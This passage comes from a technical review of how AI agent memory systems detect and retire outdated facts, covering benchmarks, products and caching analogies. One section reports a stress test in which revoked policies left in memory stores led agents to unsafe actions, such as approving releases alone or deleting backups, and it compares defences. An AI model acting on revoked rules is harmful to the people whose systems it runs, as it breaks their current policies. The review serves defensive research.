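Wang finds four ways that production systems choose between conflicting entries. In Wang's example, a patient's record lists penicillin, and a later entry lists amoxicillin. Software can keep the latest entry, keep the entry with the higher confidence score, wait for a clinician to confirm, or apply a written rule, such as the hospital's list of approved drugs. Waiting for a clinician is slow, but giving the wrong drug is worse than giving the right one late. For the price of a printer cartridge, keeping the latest entry is usually fine.

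Wang also points out that a language model choosing between conflicting facts may choose differently if given the same conflict again. The remedy is to log each decision with the facts, prompt and settings that produced it, and to reuse that decision when the same conflict recurs. Wang proves, within a formal model of database operations, that consistent results on a rerun require such a log. None of the deployed systems Wang audited kept one.

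### Whether models use the dates they see

If the prompt shows a date or version number beside each fact, the model could apply the newest-wins rule itself. Reddy and Challaram tested this, and their conclusion changed between versions of the paper. The first version, titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, recommended leaving the choice to ordinary code, but a later experiment showed that the code had contributed little.

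They used FactConsolidation, a test much like the one in Poikarayil and colleagues' experiments, with numbered statements in which higher numbers are newer. The software searched lists of four lengths, from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, and gave GPT-4o-mini the ten best matches for each of 100 questions per length. Reddy and Challaram compared three ways of getting from those ten statements to an answer:

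| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists the matching statements, then a second call picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists the matching statements, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from making the model list the relevant statements before choosing one. Having code make the choice instead added only 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest list. In the 205 cases where the list held at least two candidates, code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%, but on the longest list they chose the same statement in all 59 such cases.

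So even a small model from 2024 can usually follow version numbers once it has a short, clean list. The harder step is identifying which of ten statements are about the right subject. Reddy and Challaram reviewed about 30 wrong answers from the method that used code, and roughly half came from confusing one subject with another or failing to match differently worded relations. The stronger GPT-4o averaged 94.8% with the same method. A weakness of the comparison is that the direct-answer method also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so the first row differs from the others in more than one way.

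The advantage disappeared with real dates and more varied questions. On 45 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, listing candidates and taking the one with the latest timestamp gave 26 correct answers, against 29 for the direct method. The difference is well within chance. The rule didn't fit the five questions that only the direct method got right: three needed an explicit "yes" or "no", one asked for the previous state of something rather than the current one, and one required combining facts over a period. A rule that always returns the latest value can't answer "where did I live before Portland?", even if the store has kept the answer.

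This and Murshed's results for prompts that included years make a good case for showing dates to the model, as long as the dates are correct.

### Retiring old values by rule

An alternative is to retire the old value when the new one arrives, so that the model never has to choose. Yadav built MemStrata, a commercial memory product, around a fixed rule for doing this and described it in June 2026. Suppose the store says that the web service runs on port 8000 and the agent now reads "the service runs on port 8080". The software takes four steps:

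1. It checks whether the new sentence exactly repeats a stored one, and drops it if so.
2. A language model tries to split the sentence into a subject ("the port the service runs on"), a relation ("is") and a value ("8080"). Its instructions forbid putting the value in the subject, so that the old and new sentences produce the same subject and relation.
3. The software looks for an active record with that subject and relation. If there is none, it stores the new fact. If there is one with the same value, it treats the sentence as a repetition. If the value differs, it closes the old record with a valid-to date, links it to its replacement and stores the new one.
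4. When a question arrives, the software searches only the active records. It gives the model their original sentences, because the bare triples lost useful detail.

Yadav says the rule needs no language model. That is true of the comparison in step 3, but the comparison depends on a model splitting both sentences the same way in step 2.

Matching facts accurately by subject and relation can fix errors that search alone can't. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best time over five kilometres is 27:12 and, months later, mentions having "beat my PB of 25:50". An ordinary search for the runner's best time tends to return 27:12, because the older sentence states the time plainly and the newer one mentions it in passing. If the software files both times under "best 5K time", the phrasing no longer affects which one it returns.

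Yadav settled on exact matching after similarity scores failed to separate contradictions from restatements in the 98 labelled pairs. The two kinds had nearly equal average scores. Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's summary presents this figure as a test of restatements against contradictions, but the calculation compares restatements with all the other pairs, including sentences that add detail to a stored fact, which scored very high, and unrelated facts, which scored low. The nearly equal averages are therefore more direct evidence. Even the best available cut-off caught only 10 of the 32 restatements, along with 5 other pairs.

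To test the whole system, Yadav wrote 90 short scenarios about software, each with an old and a new version of one fact. The two versions were identical except for the value, so that no word like "deprecated" could give the answer away. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then had to give the current value. These are the results when it was not allowed to decline:

| What changed | Scenarios | Stale answers, ordinary search | Stale answers, MemStrata | Correct answers, ordinary search | Correct answers, MemStrata |
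|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code | 30 | 40% | 3% | 63% | 93% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Library versions | 20 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 95% |

Without MemStrata, the model did best on library versions, probably because a higher version number is usually the newer one. With ordinary search, the model often declined to answer when it was allowed to, and accuracy fell to between 20% and 43%. Yadav's summary leads with a similar range, which makes the gap look wider than it is among the answers the model gave.

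Yadav also tested MemStrata without the replacement rule, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Average accuracy on the four tests fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary search, so the rule produced nearly all the benefit. Another variant merged similar facts to save space, and it answered fewer questions about facts that had never changed. On a set of project questions, it answered 62% instead of 82%. Software that retires old values should therefore be careful about merging or removing facts that have not been replaced.

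Yadav calls stale answers an error that retrieval "cannot avoid by construction", but Yadav's experiments support this only for retrieval that hides the order of events. The scenarios gave the model no dates. In Murshed's tests, including dates in the prompt was enough to close the gap for a model of a similar generation. Yadav's model was also small, and the vendor designed both the product and the tests.

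The larger limitation is that the rule depends on sentences with one subject, one relation and one value. It retired the old version in about 97% of the code scenarios. In a further test, Yadav placed the changed fact in ordinary prose. Extraction worked in only about 44% of those scenarios, and MemStrata scored 62%, against 74% for a search whose results a language model had reordered. Yadav left this test out of the main results because it measured extraction more than the replacement rule, but an assistant that learns from conversation mostly receives ordinary prose.

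A literal newest-wins rule can fail even when the triple is clean. It allows a subject only one value at a time, which works for a port but not for allergies. If the developer is allergic to peanuts and later mentions shellfish, the rule would retire the peanut allergy. It also treats the order of arrival as the order of events, so the old email with the Alder Street address would replace Birch Road. The subject of the remark about a new lease is an apartment rather than a home address, so the software finds no matching record and retires nothing.

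### When a retired fact still reaches the agent

Retiring a fact has no effect unless the software that reads the store treats it as retired. Zep, a widely used memory system, and Graphiti, the open-source engine it runs on, were early examples of stores that keep retired facts. They hold memory as a graph, in which entities such as people and services are points and facts are the links between them. Each link records when the fact became true, when it stopped being true and where it came from. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the software marks the old link invalid but keeps it.

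Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, call this soft revocation and tested whether it protects an agent in five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). Each of nine scenarios had an old policy that allowed something harmful and a new one that forbade it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new policy didn't. An agent asked the store an ordinary question about the subject, received up to ten records in most systems, and then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each made every choice ten times, giving 810 trials per system for each set-up.

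The researchers filled the stores in two ways. They either wrote the old policy directly as a revoked record, where the system allowed this, or supplied plain text that described the change and left the system to work out which policy was out of date. The systems failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded the revocation.** Given plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies and marked the old one in none of the nine scenarios.
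- **The system recorded it but hid it.** Zep marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, but left the mark out of the results it sent to the application. No application could filter on it.
- **The system recorded and showed it, but still returned the record.** Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios from plain text, and its default search returned marked records along with current ones.

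When the researchers wrote the revoked record directly, Graphiti returned it in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials. With mem0, agents did so in 42.1% of trials when the researchers switched off a filter that mem0 applies by default, and in none of 810 trials with the filter on. The two mem0 conditions used identical data and differed only in that setting, which is strong evidence that returning the record caused the unsafe actions.

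Shen and colleagues think the revoked policy ranked first because old policies often had more absolute wording. A rule saying something "must be blocked" may match a question better than one saying it is "monitored".

All nine models made unsafe choices, from 15.0% of trials for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. More capable models were not consistently safer. However, the application passed the models only the text of each record, without its date or revoked mark, as the researchers say applications commonly do. The result doesn't conflict with Reddy and Challaram's finding that models can follow version information, because these models were given none.

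Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios with no safety rule in the prompt, compared with 12.9% in the five with an explicit rule against it. Most of the unsafe actions in the second group came from one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the rule alone may not explain the gap.

The 44% figure probably overstates what Graphiti's users would see. When Graphiti built its memory from plain text, agents took the unsafe action in 81 of 810 trials (10.0%). With cognee, they did so in 44 trials (5.4%). The plain text described the replacement, and some of that wording may have survived in the stored facts. With Zep, however, agents took the unsafe action in 364 trials (44.9%).

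Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the directly written records, where the unsafe rate across Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 was 43.1%. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, since nothing in the prompt showed which facts those were. Checking the agent's chosen action still left it at 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the checker the text of the revoked policies. Excluding revoked records from the search reduced it to zero in 1,620 trials.

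That filter works only on records that are visibly marked, so the team also built a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system. The guard first withholds every record that the store reports as revoked, then compares the rest in pairs. Two records conflict if they share at least 45% of the content words of the shorter one and also contain opposite terms, give entirely different quantities, or have different numbers of negations. The guard withholds the older record of a conflicting pair and reports the reason to the application. If it can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

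The rule for undated pairs corrects a mistake in an earlier version, which inferred age from the order of search results. With a store that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

Where the store showed its marks, the guard did as well as the filter, which is unsurprising because both read the same field. Its comparison of pairs matters when no mark exists, and there the results were mixed:

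| Memory built from plain text | Unsafe actions without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 364 of 810 | 315 of 810 |
| Graphiti | 81 of 810 | 83 of 810 |
| cognee | 44 of 810 | 53 of 810 |

With mem0, the guard left no unsafe actions, while the store's own filter left 5 of 810 in the default configuration and 24 when expired records were switched on. With Zep, the guard caught only 4 of the 14 revoked records, because Zep had split single policies into several links and marked only some of them. The guard also sometimes withheld current facts that only looked like conflicts. Word matching is evidently a weak substitute for a store that records and shows revocations.

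Filtering out revoked facts can still leave conclusions that an agent drew from them and saved. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by taking runs in which the agent had chosen the unsafe action and storing that decision as a new record. A fresh agent then handled a related task with revoked records filtered out. The filter removed the old policy but not the decision based on it, which looked like a current fact. The agent still chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of 356 runs, and the rate rose to 83.1% two tasks later.

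That experiment forced the store to keep the decision. When the team used Graphiti's normal intake instead, the system stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, and the unsafe rate on the next task was 7.5% with the filter on. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the forced version. The application could reduce the risk by naming the policy behind each decision in the source field, so that software can find the decision when somebody revokes the policy.

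A second agent that reads the same store does not provide an independent check. In another experiment, a reviewer agent separately queried the store about what the policy required. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. Filtering every agent's reads removed the problem, but filtering only some agents' reads would have left the other agents exposed.

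### Rewriting memory in the background, or not at all

The companies that run these systems disagree about how much to revise stored facts. According to MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, the third version of mem0 no longer compares each new fact with the old ones. It only adds facts and relies on search to rank them. The guide quotes mem0's explanation that the model can then spend its capacity "on understanding the input". Mem0 reports that its score on LongMemEval rose from 67.8 to 93.4 and that extraction takes about half as long.

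Adding everything is a reasonable trade if the search can rank the current fact first. Murshed's results show that plain embedding search often can't, and that an overall score can rise while the score on questions about changed facts falls. It is safest when the software also keeps accurate dates and shows them to the model.

OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with ChatGPT. When memory launched in April 2024, ChatGPT saved individual notes during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to, and these notes went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past conversations and writes up what they reveal about the user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a more capable version, presents this process as the new basis of ChatGPT's memory. Users can read a summary of the result, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics not to raise.

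In OpenAI's example, a user mentions a coming trip and the memory reads "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the process changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

OpenAI tests this with requests where the passage of time changes the right answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the new system scored 75.1%, up from 52.2% for the previous year's. It still gets about one answer in four wrong on a test that OpenAI designed. ChatGPT did better on recalling facts about the user, at 82.8%. The freshness score also covers a narrower problem than stale memory in general, because the software can often know in advance when a trip will end, whereas the developer's address has no end date.

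Anthropic has a background process with the same name for its Claude agents. According to Glasp, a second-hand source, it writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit, while ChatGPT's users see only a summary. If so, Claude's users could more easily check what a rewrite had changed.

A rewrite can also introduce an error. If the user cancelled the Singapore trip without telling ChatGPT, "You went to Singapore" was never true. Once July is over, the most ChatGPT could safely record from the date alone is that the user had planned to go.

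## Finding older memories that a new fact undermines

A user tells an assistant that they bike to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, even though the user didn't mention cycling in the new message. A rule that retires older records with the same subject and relation would not retire the commute record, because the new fact is about the user's leg.

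Chao and colleagues use this example to explain implicit conflict, which they define by two conditions:

- The new message, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, implies that something an earlier message supported is no longer true.
- No later message, including the new one, says so outright. "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I take the bus now" would make the conflict explicit.

They divide these conflicts into two types. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages are about the same thing but imply different values for it, as with a Seattle address and a new lease in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one thing, which makes a belief about something else false. For example, the broken leg changes the user's health, which rules out the bike.

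The new fact only rules out the bike for a while, so it will become outdated too. Chao and colleagues allowed for this in their test by estimating how long each new fact would matter and dating the questions within that period.

The developer's move to Portland causes both types of conflict. It directly contradicts the Alder Street address and undermines the note about the nearest parcel locker. But some facts that depend on the address remain true. Seattle and Portland are in the same time zone, so a note about the best hours for calling clients is still right. The assistant has to recognize that the move affects the parcel locker note while keeping the note about calling hours.

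### Three ways to ask about an outdated fact

Chao and colleagues' test, STALE, came out in May 2026 and contains 400 implicit conflicts, half of each type. Language models wrote the messages, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages sits in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. The test asks three questions about each conflict, for a total of 1,200:

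- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A presupposing question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An everyday request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as asking for the best way to get to a meeting at the office.

The models read the whole history, or a shortened version that kept both key sessions if the full one didn't fit. Another model marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of the disagreements were good answers that it had rejected. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

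| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Same attribute, presupposing | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Same attribute, everyday | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Propagated, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Propagated, presupposing | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Propagated, everyday | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
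| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models and memory systems. On same-attribute conflicts, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the questions that presupposed the old fact. For example, it could usually work out that the user had moved when asked, but it mostly went along with questions that assumed the user hadn't.

The presupposition is always false in STALE, but not in ordinary use. A user who asks for a new bike route two months after the accident may have recovered, in which case an assistant that insisted the leg was still broken would be annoying and wrong. An answer could pass the test without insisting on this, just by acknowledging the new fact, so "Is your leg better?" should have been enough. The low scores therefore show that models rarely notice the discrepancy.

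The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on the original test. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 conflicts, but gave it about 5,700 tokens of passages found by search instead of the full history. The model correctly answered 39.5% of all questions and 21.5% of the presupposing questions about same-attribute conflicts. The search found both the old and the new statement only about 58% of the time, so the score depends on the search as well as the model.

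### When the new evidence is in the prompt

Chao and colleagues also tested five memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini. LightMem scored highest, at 17.8% overall, and they traced where it went wrong.

The first failure came when LightMem stored the new evidence. It looked up the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. That is about 2% of all the conflicts, so nearly every outdated entry stayed in the store as if it were current.

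The other failure occurred when LightMem retrieved 20 entries to answer a question. The new evidence was among them for 77.5% of the direct and presupposing questions, but the model still got 56.1% of those direct questions and 99.0% of those presupposing questions wrong. For everyday requests, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, and the model failed in 78.6% of those cases.

One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the model said the user now lived in Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources in a question worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the model began with advice about Seattle. For that question, the old Seattle entry ranked first and the best Austin entry ranked tenth.

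Ranking doesn't fully explain the failures, because the model failed more often on everyday requests, where the outdated entry came first 25.5% of the time, than on direct questions, where it came first 88.2% of the time. Part of the problem seems to be how models use what they have read. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on values that change during a conversation. When an open model answered with an old value, the researchers could often still recover the new one from its internal activity. In Qwen and Pythia models, they traced the error to the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each part of the text gets and which favoured the old values. Their test used successive values of the same variable, so it provides little evidence about propagated conflicts, where the model must first work out that anything has changed.

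Some memory systems are also designed to limit deletion. *MemSkill* (2026) initially instructs its memory manager to delete a record only on explicit evidence and, if uncertain, to "prefer no action over deletion". This makes sense if deletion is permanent, but an implicit conflict comes with no explicit evidence, so the outdated record would stay.

### Judging old records when the evidence arrives

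Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, tries to settle each conflict when it stores the new message. It files facts under ten areas of life, such as health and mobility, and under narrower slots within each area. Some slots, such as the user's home city, normally hold one value, while others can hold several. This avoids the mistake of letting a shellfish allergy replace a peanut allergy. After the message about the broken leg, CUPMem would go through these steps:

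1. A language model extracts the change and files it under health and mobility.
2. The software gathers old records that the change might affect. It looks in the same area and in any other areas that a model expects the change to reach, such as routine and transport. It also takes a limited number of records from the rest of the store in case the model overlooked something.
3. A model judges each record. It can keep the record, mark it stale, replace its value, or mark the current value as unknown. Here the bike is no longer a safe assumption, but the user hasn't said how they get to work now, so "unknown" fits best.
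4. When a question arrives, the software checks what it presupposes. The answering model may treat only active records as current. Stale ones count as history, and the software blocks any premise that relies on a stale or unknown value.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It answered 78% of the presupposing questions correctly for same-attribute conflicts and 75% for propagated ones, which makes sense because step 4 looks for false premises. But it handled only 32% and 43% of the everyday requests correctly. It got about 90% of the direct questions right, so it had usually retired the right record, but the model still didn't use that update when planning a trip to the office.

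The same researchers designed the test and the prototype. They say they wrote CUPMem's list of areas independently of the test and fixed it beforehand, but the list and the test both cover everyday personal facts, so the list was likely to suit the test.

Results from other teams are mixed. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with the larger Qwen3.5-122B on 60 propagated conflicts from STALE. It scored 80.6% overall and 75% on everyday requests, while their own method scored 58.9% overall. A stronger model may fix much of the weakness on everyday requests, but the comparison is loose because they rewrote the cases as stories about an agent that leaves a team and later returns. CUPMem also used about 2 million tokens per case, four times as many as their method and nine times as many as the simplest methods.

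*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight memory systems on four sets of questions about medical records. CUPMem came last on all four when GPT-5 wrote the answers. One likely reason is that its slots for everyday life are a poor fit for years of prescriptions and laboratory results.

### Following a change to claims, summaries and plans

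CUPMem relies on a model to predict which areas a change will affect. An agent could instead keep links from each fact to the conclusions that depend on it. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when those reasons no longer held. *PACMI* applies this idea to agent memory.

Suppose the agent has stored that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. That record supports a claim that the hotel suits the trip, and the agent used the claim when it decided to recommend the hotel. It now learns that Hotel X is sold out on that date. A language model compares this evidence with the old records and picks out the one that it directly replaces. Ordinary code then follows the links and gives each record one of four states:

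- **Superseded:** the record that rooms were available, because newer evidence replaces it.
- **Needs verification:** the claim that the hotel suits the trip, because it has lost its support.
- **Historical only:** the decision to recommend the hotel. The agent did make that decision, but it shouldn't act on it now.
- **Active:** every record that the change doesn't reach.

One active record closely resembles the outdated one but doesn't depend on it. It might say that Hotel X serves breakfast until ten. Software that retired the records most similar to the outdated one would probably discard this record too, but software that followed the links would keep it.

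A record's state changes its search score but does not cause it to be deleted. For a question about the present, an active record gains 0.12 and one that needs verification gains 0.04, while a historical record loses 0.10 and a superseded one loses 0.22. For a question about the past, the search favours historical and superseded records instead. If several links lead to the same record, the record takes the state furthest from active.

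In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, *PACMI* reports 3 wrong answers, against 29 for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise, and most of it was due to a separate check for such premises. Without the check, the system got 50 of those 100 questions wrong instead of 3. Turning off the step that follows links raised the errors only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). But each case had only six old records and the prompt had room for five entries, so the answering model nearly always saw the new evidence even without the links. The links could matter more in a large store, where a search is more likely to miss that evidence.

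The results also support keeping old values. A comparison system that rewrote records in place answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while *PACMI* got them all right.

The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the links. Every case also had the same chain of three records, and the change affected all three. The test therefore never included a dependent fact that stays valid after the change, like the developer's calling hours.

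Working out the consequences without such help is much harder. In *MEME* (2026), a test with 100 simulated histories, a user may say which medicine they would switch to if they developed high blood pressure, and later report that they have it, so the right answer is the new medicine. In other cases, no rule covers the change, and the right answer is that the old value has become uncertain. Six memory systems, all using GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 3% on questions with a rule and 2% on those without one. Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change, but their searches missed the change or the model didn't use it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the whole test when given only the relevant facts, so the questions were answerable.

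The biggest improvement came from a system that kept its notes in a single file and used Claude Opus 4.7 to maintain them. When the user reported a change, the model immediately wrote the consequences into the file, so a later search could find the new medicine directly. The system closed only part of the gap and cost about 23 times as much as the baseline.

Summaries and plans need the same treatment as individual facts. *PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that stores a refund policy and later receives a corrected one. Replacing the policy doesn't change the summaries the agent wrote from the old version, nor does it clear the server's cache, which keeps computations from when the model read the old text and reuses them. Ganguly's prototype links the summaries and cached computations to the original record, so one correction invalidates them all.

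In a trial with 48 exchanges and a simulated model, a version that reused cached work without these links reused outdated material 17 times, while the full version never did. Ganguly also tried a real model with only 230 million parameters. After a correction, all 27 of its answers were wrong without the links and right with them. The model only had to repeat an identifier from its prompt, so the trial shows that invalidation works once the links exist.

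The software can link summaries and plans to their sources fairly easily, by listing the records that were in the prompt when the model wrote them. Some of those records will have made no difference, so a change to one is a reason to check the summary or plan rather than delete it. For data from outside, the server may be able to send a similar list. Linking a fact about someone's leg to one about their commute is harder, because the two facts came from separate conversations and no log connects them. A model has to infer that dependency, as in CUPMem.

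### Checking the answer before sending it

Sun and He check the answer itself. In their example, an assistant drafts weekend ideas for a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin, but the draft is still based on the user living in Seattle.

An ordinary fact-checker, which compares each claim in a draft with the store, can miss an outdated premise that the draft never states. For example, a draft can recommend a ferry ride without stating that the user lives in Seattle. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated premise in 88% of direct questions, all questions that presupposed it and 38% of everyday requests. Giving the checker examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the rate for everyday requests to 13%.

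Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each current value, even if the draft never mentions it. A model proposes each change and supplies one quotation for the old value and one for the new. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation comes from a single stored entry and that the new entry is later. A change that passes can trigger a rewrite of the draft. The code can't judge whether the new statement replaces the old one. When the researchers planted 290 pairs with genuine quotations and correct dates but no replacement, it accepted them all.

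StateAuditor raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on all 1,200 STALE questions from 39.5% to 73.6%. An earlier version without the quotation step reached 68.6%. Scores on everyday requests rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and from 49.0% to 75.5% for propagated ones. The resulting scores are far above CUPMem's original scores on the same requests, but StateAuditor used much stronger models. It did not improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 cases, and its checks added about five seconds to each answer.

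### Missed changes and wrongly discarded facts

Overall accuracy can hide the loss of valid memories, so a designer needs to measure both how much valid information an agent keeps and how much invalid information it rejects. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, an agent with Qwen3.5-122B rejected all of the invalid information and kept none of the valid information, but still scored 96.4% on overall accuracy. Their own method scored lower, at 94.3%, even though it kept 96.0% of the valid information and rejected 98.8% of the invalid.

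Haghifam and colleagues did this for medical records, where a new medicine may replace an old one or add to it. They compared three ways of deciding which records to move to the archive:

| Method | Real replacements found | Records wrongly archived |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that lets newer values replace older ones | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| Model judges records found by similarity | 51.6% | 12.3% |
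| Model judges records found by similarity and medical links | 53.9% | 7.6% |

The last method was better on both measures, so a designer doesn't always have to trade one error for the other. Even the best method missed nearly half of the real replacements, though. The links mainly prevented mistakes, perhaps by showing the model that two treatments belonged together, and did little to find more replacements. In another of the team's tests, removing the link types raised the share of records in the archive from 23.6% to 63.3%, and answers got worse.

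Whether it is worse to retire a valid memory or keep an outdated one depends on the fact. If the assistant wrongly retires the developer's preferred brand of paper, it has to ask again, but wrongly retiring a record of a peanut allergy could be dangerous. Archiving a record or marking it "needs verification" is easier to undo than deleting it, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

Asking the user avoids both errors but can lead to unnecessary questions. Sun and He's full system rewrote 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly to add a question. Between 56% and 94% of these questions were unnecessary, depending on which model judged them. A version that rewrote an answer only when it had found a definite change scored 72.3% on STALE, compared with 73.6% for the full system, and altered 3% of the answers that needed no correction. If 50 out of 1,000 requests depended on a changed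 fact, the full system would alter about 760 of the other 950 answers, and the restricted version about 28. The restricted version is therefore the better choice for an assistant that someone uses every day.

The remaining choice is when to do this work. If the system marks records at write time, it works out each change once, and every later question and every other agent can benefit. But it must guess which consequences will matter, and a wrong judgement stays in the store. Merging records as they arrive is a particular risk. *DynamicMem* (2026) followed a user's changed preference as the history grew. The score of A-Mem, which merges similar notes, fell from 89% to 39%, while a system that only added new records fell from 88% to 63%. The paper attributes the difference to the second system storing each new statement as a separate entry, so that a changed preference doesn't erase the earlier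 one or blend into it.

An agent that reasons at read time knows the question and can concentrate on the facts that affect it. But this reasoning delays every answer and can use only what the search returns, which in Sun and He's case often left out one of the two statements. It can work alongside an existing memory system. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) added a single model call to six memory and retrieval systems to track which facts had replaced others. The share of answers that reflected the current state rose by 32 to 67 points on the paper's own test.

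The two approaches fail in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. When the developer mentions the lease in Portland, the assistant can retire the Seattle address at once and mark the parcel locker as needing verification. It can leave the calling hours alone, because a model can easily confirm that the time zone is the same. Before it pays for a delivery, it can check the finished order against the list of recent changes, in case the order still uses the old locker.

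## Expiry times and change notices: what caching offers

All of the methods so far depend on evidence reaching the agent, so none can catch a silent change. Web browsers face the same problem. A browser keeps a cache, a collection of copies of pages and images, to avoid downloading them again, and a website can change the originals without notifying the browser. The rules for when a program may trust a cached copy are decades old.

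### How a web cache avoids using old copies

Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke set out these rules in *HTTP Caching*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages.

A server can send each page with a freshness lifetime, the number of seconds during which a browser may reuse its copy without checking with the server. An expiry time does the same for a stored fact. The HTTP caching standard calls a copy "stale" once its lifetime ends, even if the original hasn't changed. Likewise, an expired fact may well still be true.

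A copy's age runs from the moment the server produced or last confirmed it, including any time it spent in other caches. An agent should count age the same way. If the assistant finds the Alder Street address in an email from 2024, the fact is already two years old on the day it enters the store. The standard also requires a cache without a clock to check each copy before every use. A language model has no clock, so the agent's software has to calculate the ages.

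When a copy expires, the browser can avoid downloading the page again if it hasn't changed. The server can give each version of a page a version stamp called an entity tag, or ETag, a short string that changes when the page does. The browser sends this tag back in a conditional request. If the tag still matches, the server replies "304 Not Modified" without sending the page, and the browser resets the copy's age. Otherwise the server sends the new version.

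The assistant could save the ETag of the shop's product page with the cartridge's price and make the same request before ordering. The ETag covers the whole page, so a new customer review might change it while the price stays at $38. The assistant would then reread the page unnecessarily, which would do little harm.

A source can also send a notice when something changes. The HTTP standard defines no such message from server to browser, but it does cover changes that pass through a cache. When a program successfully updates a page, any cache that handled the request must discard its copy or recheck it before the next use, but other caches are not notified. Similarly, if the assistant moves the web service to port 8080, it should mark the old port number as stale in the same step, but a colleague's agent with a separate store will still have port 8000.

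A server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools, can notify an agent when the server's list of tools changes. In *TTL for List Results*, McCaffrey (2026) explains that these notices weren't enough because they need extra software on both sides and a connection that stays open, which many programs can't easily support. An agent that receives no notices also can't tell whether the list changes once a day or once a second. MCP therefore added a lifetime in milliseconds to these lists. A notice cancels the remaining time, and the agent may also fetch the list early if a tool call fails unexpectedly.

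McCaffrey calls the lifetime "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", and in practice it may not even be an estimate. According to Model Context Protocol's developer guide *Caching hints*, the software sets the lifetime to zero by default, so the lifetime is useful only if the server's developer chooses a number.

When a cache can't reach the server to check an expired copy, HTTP normally lets it use the copy anyway, but the server can forbid this and require the cache to return an error instead. The standard reserves that rule for cases where using an unchecked copy could cause incorrect operation, such as "a silently unexecuted financial transaction". Microsoft recommends a similar approach for agents, which should show an unchecked value only if the application's policy permits it, and should include the value's source and date. The assistant could then tell the developer what cartridges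 cost in March but couldn't rely on that price to make a payment.

### Working out an expiry time

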